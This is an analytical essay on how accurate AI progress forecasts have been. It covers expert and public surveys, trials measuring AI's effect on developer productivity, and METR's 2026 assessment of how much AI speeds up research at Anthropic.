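Over eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years. Forecasters who took full account of the evidence each time should sometimes have moved their date later, but these groups moved it earlier three times in a row. That suggests they were slow to account for recent progress, although each survey had different respondents and three changes are a short record.

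A response rate of 10% could bias the results if researchers with certain views answered more often. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says the project pays respondents and doesn't mention AI risk in the invitation. In 2023, when 15% responded, people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else. So worried researchers probably didn't skew the answers about risk.

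That check doesn't cover the dates, which could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and were less likely to respond, which would make the dates too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

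The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey in 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. LEAP experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the AI Impacts question had no deadline and included disempowerment, which could happen without that many deaths.

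### Why "all occupations" gives a date 56 years later

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, compared with 2042 for all tasks. The gap was larger in the previous survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

The gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Differences between respondents probably don't explain the gap, since AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random. The researchers say they don't know why it is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may account for some of it.

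One plausible reason is that the two phrases bring different examples to mind. "Every task" suggests translating a page or folding a shirt, while "all occupations" makes people think of the job that would be automated last, perhaps a judge or a nurse. People may also see an occupation as more than a list of tasks, because someone has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction when they argue that passing the bar exam is not the same as practicing law.

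Wording can have even larger effects. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

How well the survey supports the modest-gains view depends heavily on which of the two AI Impacts dates people cite. AI researchers seem to expect machines to overtake people at everything within a typical career if the date is 2042, but the survey seems to support a slow change over several generations if it is 2098. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that people report the earlier date far more often, and combined the two questions into a single estimate. That seems better than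 choosing one, because neither wording is clearly more accurate.

### Opinion on the speed of AI

The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's early forecasts. Yet the polling center AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most US adults think AI is moving too fast. People can want a slower pace without expecting superintelligence. In Wave 8, the public was also much less confident than experts that AI would be good for the country.

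Published AI researchers were evenly split between faster and slower AI development when AI Impacts asked, in its December 2024 survey, which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Faster progress was the choice of 34%, slower progress of 34%, and the current pace of 29%. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. In a more recent but much smaller Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

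### How the forecasts scored

The Wave 8 forecast for the 80% time horizon had nearly come true before the survey closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the best result was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and almost matched the medians for experts and forecasters. Measured in doublings, AI had already made 89% of the progress that the median expert expected by December.

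The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was further off. Soon after Wave 4 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd, writing in October 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. However, GPT-5.2's 33% came from solving five of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but solving a few more problems on such a short test doesn't amount to four years of progress.

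AI also entered everyday work somewhat faster than panelists expected. Most of them thought it would assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. It was already about 4.1% in late 2024, so panelists had in effect predicted no growth.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had a similar result. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts both beat educated members of the public, and neither group beat the other overall. Both underestimated AI progress, including scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. But they overestimated improvements in climate technology, so a general reluctance to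 predict technical progress can't explain their errors on AI.

Todd compared groups' AI forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader predicted a development within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd's own five formal forecasts were higher than most. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and his other two forecasts were much too low.

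This ranking is useful but tentative. Company leaders often make vague claims, which are easy to score generously, and Todd worked out the adjustment for their optimism after seeing the results. The order of superforecasters and experts has also changed. They tied in the tournament. In LEAP's first waves, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, but by Wave 8 superforecasters predicted earlier dates for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

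Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who placed third in the AI Digest survey, used everyday projects as well as tests. In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and 20% for the harder one. Cotra published scores for all ten in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

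| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Done: Claude finished two Pokémon games | Not done |
| Organizing events | Unclear: a child's birthday party | Far from done: a wedding with 100 guests |
| Making videos | Not done, but on track | Not done |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Done in spirit |

If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (five times 0.8 plus five times 0.2). Counting the doubtful cases in mathematics and game design, it had completed four by August 13, compared with about three at an even pace. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits Cotra's own judgment that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. It was far ahead in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video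 and organizing.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his early errors on uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the old and new trends. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one was 14, so the halfway value is 10. Over 18 months, that gives a rise of 15 points, while the faster trend gives 21. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the 6-point difference is more than one doubling.

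Averaging the two trends was reasonable at the time and would have looked wise if progress had slowed again, but it became a worse choice with each further month of fast progress.

Todd also made the mistake of expecting benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points, and many others probably did the same. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding 2 points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. At low scores, doubling has been the better guide. It has to fail later, since no score can exceed 100%, but by then the 2-point forecast is already far too low.

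Superforecasters may also have been too used to predicting little change. They built their record mainly on geopolitical questions, where things usually stay much as they are. With AI, this habit leads to forecasts close to the latest known value, such as the 4% for AI-assisted work.

The choice of questions also introduces bias. A forecasting question needs a clear outcome, and AI tends to do best at tasks with clear outcomes. Cotra makes this point about the ten tasks, which were partly chosen because they were easy to specify. So a forecaster who judged AI's overall progress correctly could still be too pessimistic on most of the questions that can be scored.

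### Whether errors about benchmarks carry over to society

Most forecasters who greatly underestimated AI's benchmark scores were right to expect little effect on output and employment so far. There is only weak evidence yet that they also underestimate AI's social effects.

That combination has two possible explanations. Forecasters may have overestimated the effect of a given level of ability, and their two errors canceled out. Or the effects may lag several years behind ability, in which case almost any forecast for 2026 would have been right. A forecast of no visible effect after 18 months is too easy to count for much. Neither explanation supports raising every forecast of social change by the size of the error in the benchmark forecasts.

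Cotra's results give one reason for caution, because AI solved difficult mathematics well before it could be trusted to organize a wedding, even though companies have a strong incentive to sell that service. A wedding planner has to deal with caterers, photographers and late replies for months without a serious mistake, and Cotra expects AI's weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter a lot there. Much ordinary work is more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem. Cotra also declined to raise the probability of more extreme outcomes just because smaller milestones came early.

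The share of work that AI assists with is the best early measure of diffusion. It rose by about 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and the end of 2025. It will reach about 14% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by that amount each year, or about 30% if it keeps growing by 39% a year. The experts' forecast of 18% could therefore still turn out to be too high or much too low.

Even if AI use reached 30%, that wouldn't refute claim C unless there was also damage elsewhere, because people can use a tool widely and keep their jobs. The forecast for white-collar employment tests the claim more directly. If AI use rises far above 18% and employment still grows by about 2%, the experts will have underestimated how widely AI would spread but been right that society could absorb it. If employment falls sharply, their error about AI's abilities will have been an early warning of disruption.

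## Trials of AI help with software developers

Researchers have most often used programmers to test whether AI speeds up research. Programmers adopted AI early, their projects have a dated record of every change, and much of AI research is programming. The results range from a large gain to a loss, partly because the studies used different tools, code and measures of output.

### METR's trial of early 2025

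*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

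Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, work took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown is only just statistically significant. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large speed-up that forecasters had predicted. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

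After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, although it had slowed them down. On these averages, a developer who spent two hours on a task with AI thought it would have taken two and a half hours without it, when it would have taken about an hour and forty minutes.

The same developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged how AI affected the time a task took, which required comparing the task with a version they never did. Surveys about AI and productivity ask people to make the same comparison.

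Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also sat idle a little more.

METR tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
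- They knew their own code so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked knowledge that the projects' regular contributors had never written down.

The evidence went against six other explanations, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. It was unclear for the remaining ten, including the possibility that the developers used AI less skillfully than most. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rely on any single explanation. They also say the results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

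### Why the follow-up was unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to labor uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04.

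Neither result is statistically significant, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal of AI tools' effect at that time. One problem was that participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI. More and more developers refused to take part, so the study was missing the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

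Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the others, for a true saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the remaining six take five and a half hours with AI instead of six, and the trial would measure a saving of only about 8%.

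Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on one task while an agent worked on another, and then couldn't say how long either had taken. Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, though it called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. This conclusion is fair, because the largest gains go unmeasured when developers refuse to take part or withhold tasks. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives it some support. It found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Developers can apparently tell to some degree where AI will help, so the tasks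 they withheld were probably not typical.

The second trial did not support the explanation that developers' familiarity with their code kept AI from helping. Many of the new recruits came from smaller and younger projects, where AI should have helped more if the explanation were right, yet their estimated gain was smaller than the other participants'. The intervals overlap too much for this to be strong evidence against the explanation.

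### Later measurements by METR

With so few people willing to work without AI, METR tried other methods. METR (2026) had a language model review 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven METR staff in January 2026 and estimate how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because the model tended to overestimate the time needed without AI, and people sometimes did jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

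The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that assigns tasks one at a time could miss gains from running agents in parallel, though the extra tasks done this way may also be less valuable.

Technical workers in METR's survey also looked back to estimate AI's effect. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in the first trial believed about their speed. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times what it was without AI. If people still overestimated by the same factor, the 2 would shrink to about 1.3. Nobody knows whether they do, and the survey covered other kinds of workers and was about value instead of time. METR's own staff, who know about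 the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

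That is a large difference between two models that are both far better than any in the 2025 trial. But it came from a pilot with a single task where progress is easy to measure, and such tasks suit AI. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

### More code, but not clearly more software

Company studies usually count output instead of timing tasks, and they differ in what they count. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research and found 187 productivity-related measures, with a typical study using five.

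Before agents became common, Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26% among 4,867 developers, but little or none for senior staff who knew their code well. This result is consistent with METR's explanation of its first trial.

Coding agents had an effect of similar size at Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the company's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot CLI. It measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to a project. Early users merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded after four months.

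Microsoft engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those tools. However, the early users had chosen to try the agents, and they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the comparison didn't account for. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a larger study, followed the work further, until a feature was finished. It used records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

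| Measure | Change with AI assistants | Change with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved code changes | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change |

The rise in pull requests is nearly the same as at Microsoft, which makes both figures more believable. The similarity also suggests that the Microsoft study might have found a much smaller gain if it had counted finished features. Chen and Stratton can't rule out a gain of up to 12% in finished work, so agents may have helped somewhat, but by much less than the extra code implies. Code counts from AI companies, such as the eightfold rise at Anthropic that Kwa analyzed, need at least as much caution.

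Code review, in which colleagues check each change before it is merged, seems to account for most of the lost gain. After companies adopted agents, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of employees who review code grew by 14%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of changes reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some reviewing, but only on 10.8% of pull requests.

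Review is thus, for now, the slow step that Amdahl's law would predict. Chen and Stratton expect this bottleneck to shrink if AI's code gets better and needs less checking. Testing could become the next bottleneck. In the 2025 trial, the researchers saw early signs that agents working alone could often write the core of a change but left out tests and documentation that the projects required.

### Projects with almost no review

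In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, a US government order cut off all access to the model for 19 days. This made it possible to test whether people get more work done with a better model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 users who had to switch, mostly to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a programming benchmark. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher while they had Fable 5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

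The share of pull requests merged within a week had almost no room to rise. In a sample of their public pull requests, these developers had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 92.7% of theirs merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven points.

Hua's count of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more, so a large immediate jump in output is unlikely. But the comparison covered only one week on either side of each upgrade, which is hardly long enough for people to take on more ambitious work, and a difficult change counts the same as a trivial one.

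These results are compatible with METR's 1.8-fold speed-up. In METR's experiment, everyone worked on one demanding problem, and better solutions scored higher. If most pull requests are small changes that Opus 4.8 could already handle, a stronger model makes little difference. This supports the modest-gains view of everyday programming, but it is weaker evidence about research, where the hardest problems matter more.

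### Old results that people still quote

In July 2026, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%") covered METR's first trial. Developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, which is a 16% drop in output per hour. They had finished the trial 13 months before the article. The time horizon of the best models, which doubles every four to seven months, had doubled two or three times since then. In February 2026, METR had written that developers were probably faster with AI by then.

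Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed posts that presented METR's follow-up study as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR had warned against relying on that number.

People keep citing favorable results for just as long. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that the most repeated productivity figure was a 55% gain in speed. It came from GitHub's own experiment, in which 95 developers spent about two hours building a simple web server. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (October 2026) reported the three-company experiments after a journal published them, but Chen and Stratton cite a version from 2024.

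Because journal publication takes years, a published trial may test a coding tool that went out of date within months. Newer trials would help, but comparing the latest AI with no AI, the comparison people most want, now requires programmers who are willing to work without AI.

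## How much AI speeds up AI research inside the leading companies

Programmers can write more code without producing better AI any sooner. Testing claim B directly requires measuring how fast an AI company's models are improving and estimating how much of any speed-up came from AI. Only the companies have the data for this, and they released little of it before 2026. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

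### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's list of the data, quoted by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently models trained, headcount, computing power, code output, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done alone. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

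METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The biggest weakness is secrecy. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

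Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The safety argument is fair, but both reasons favor secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which one led to any particular redaction. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and points to OpenAI, which has published more detailed data about its own research.

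Anthropic let METR publish the graph of index scores, so outsiders can recalculate how much faster the scores are rising. Because of the redactions, they can't check much of the reasoning about why the scores are rising faster.

### Estimating a change of slope

The graph shows the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Each point is a model, plotted by score and date. For unreleased models, the date is when most Anthropic employees could use them. A steady pace of improvement would put the points along a straight line, and a change of pace would bend it. The acceleration is the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it. With the bend at October 2025, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

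In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew the graph in several ways and put the later slope at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15. METR's report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, describes the result as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

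The ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. If Anthropic's normal pace was really 20 points a year and some disappointing models held it down to 15, the rise to 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.45. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

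The stated interval is also too narrow, because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how much harder the difficult tasks are than the easy ones, which nobody can observe directly. According to Brinsa, changing the assumed spread of difficulty moves the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on the redacted evidence, was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and some of the team disagreed with the main conclusion.

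A lasting increase in slope can also be hard to tell from a one-time jump. At the old slope of 15 points a year, a single jump of 14 points would produce the same total rise over a year as a steady slope of 29. The two would differ only afterwards, when a company that had made one jump would return to 15 points a year. Looking only at released models, a reader could believe that Anthropic made a jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. METR had three newer models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Their scores kept climbing steeply, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they are why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. In dprkay's version, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

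Epoch AI faced the same problem when it tested whether AI progress in general had sped up. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for models without training to reason step by step and a steeper one, beginning with a jump, for models with it. But several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

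The best objection to METR's interpretation also involves reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that the frontier's speed-up of about twofold in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they had their own twofold speed-up, so each company has accelerated once. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to provide it.

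This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic has almost certainly become faster, but the 1.9 probably includes some catching up, so it does not measure the acceleration of AI in general.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that the change in slope was not caused by faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training. The old slope already reflects steady growth in that computing power, so it could have changed the slope only by growing faster.

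METR estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's own staff don't agree on the figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure that the AI 2027 team used in its November forecasts. If the pace across all developers is 1.4 times the old one, the same share gives an AI speedup of about 1.3 times, which most people would call modest.

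The judgment went against METR's expectations. According to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Researchers who change their minds after seeing private data deserve somewhat more trust than those whose data confirmed what they already believed, but they can still be wrong.

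The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation, which Naam summarizes. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training computing power covers only part of this explanation, because companies can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

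The two explanations also overlap, because companies now spend a great deal on AI for their own researchers. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An economist could count this spending as an input, while METR would count its results as help from AI. A fair test would need to separate spending on agents from other spending, and no company has published those figures.

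Staff estimates are much higher than 1.7 and much less reliable. In October, Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They answered informal Slack polls by adding emoji to messages. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If the labor uplift were 12, the square-root formula would give a research pace about 3.5 times as fast as without AI.

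METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. According to Redwood Research, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey would mean that the company would be just as well off with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as when coding. Few people would agree if the question were put that way.

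OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question about trade-offs and published the median answers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). To keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. By the same reasoning, researchers whose productivity had truly quadrupled should be willing to give up 75% of their team.

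That is a rough estimate, since people would also miss what their absent colleagues know, and the trade was hypothetical. But considering the trade makes people think about what they would lose, unlike a question about how many times faster they are. Under the square-root formula, a labor uplift of 1.7 makes research about 1.3 times as fast.

Code counts are the most impressive figures and the hardest to interpret. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A reader of Kwa's analysis of an earlier count pointed out a limit on how much of such a rise can be useful. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every useful piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking about results,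 then useful code could only double even if coding took no time at all. Any larger rise must include code that nobody would have bothered to write before, unless code has begun to replace some of the other work.

Brinsa describes METR's interview with an Anthropic researcher whose colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program. With AI's help, they now try far more ideas. This is a real gain, but each additional idea probably adds less, because people tend to test their best ideas first.

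### Who directs the research

Everything METR heard about Anthropic's research in October was consistent with humans directing it. Staff said AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, however, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work.

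The two accounts are compatible if AI mostly leads the smaller and more routine jobs. A research program involves a few important decisions, such as what to put into the next large training run, and many minor ones, such as how to clean up a dataset. AI could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the important decisions. The speed of the change is harder to reconcile with the modest-gains view. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That assumes the rest of the work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of it was, which seems unlikely.

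OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to its September report on the system, *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

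By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work, up from less than one in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These hours don't show who set the direction of the research, since a company could run a thousand agents on one person's idea. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into phases of research, from choosing a direction to writing up the results. Use grew in every phase, but agents seldom did high-level planning. They have taken over a lot of troubleshooting. One team stopped holding support sessions with human staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

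*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested AI's judgment about experiments, a skill many people expected to stay human for longest, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment, so that the test measured the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, drawn from a group of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of AI on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

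This weakens two arguments for modest gains. If AI chooses experiments well, human judgment limits research less, and the same chips produce more findings, which eases the shortage of computing power. But people had chosen the eight problems. The agents that failed Narayanan and Kapoor's test in August had a broader task, turning a question into a whole paper. They also ran on an older model, Opus 4.8, which may explain part of the difference. Choosing the next experiment on a set problem is easier than recognizing, after four days, that the whole approach needs to change.

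### Minutes or hours

If agents are this good, they should be able to take on long pieces of real work inside the companies that make them. OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine widely different success rates. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looks finished can contain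 mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

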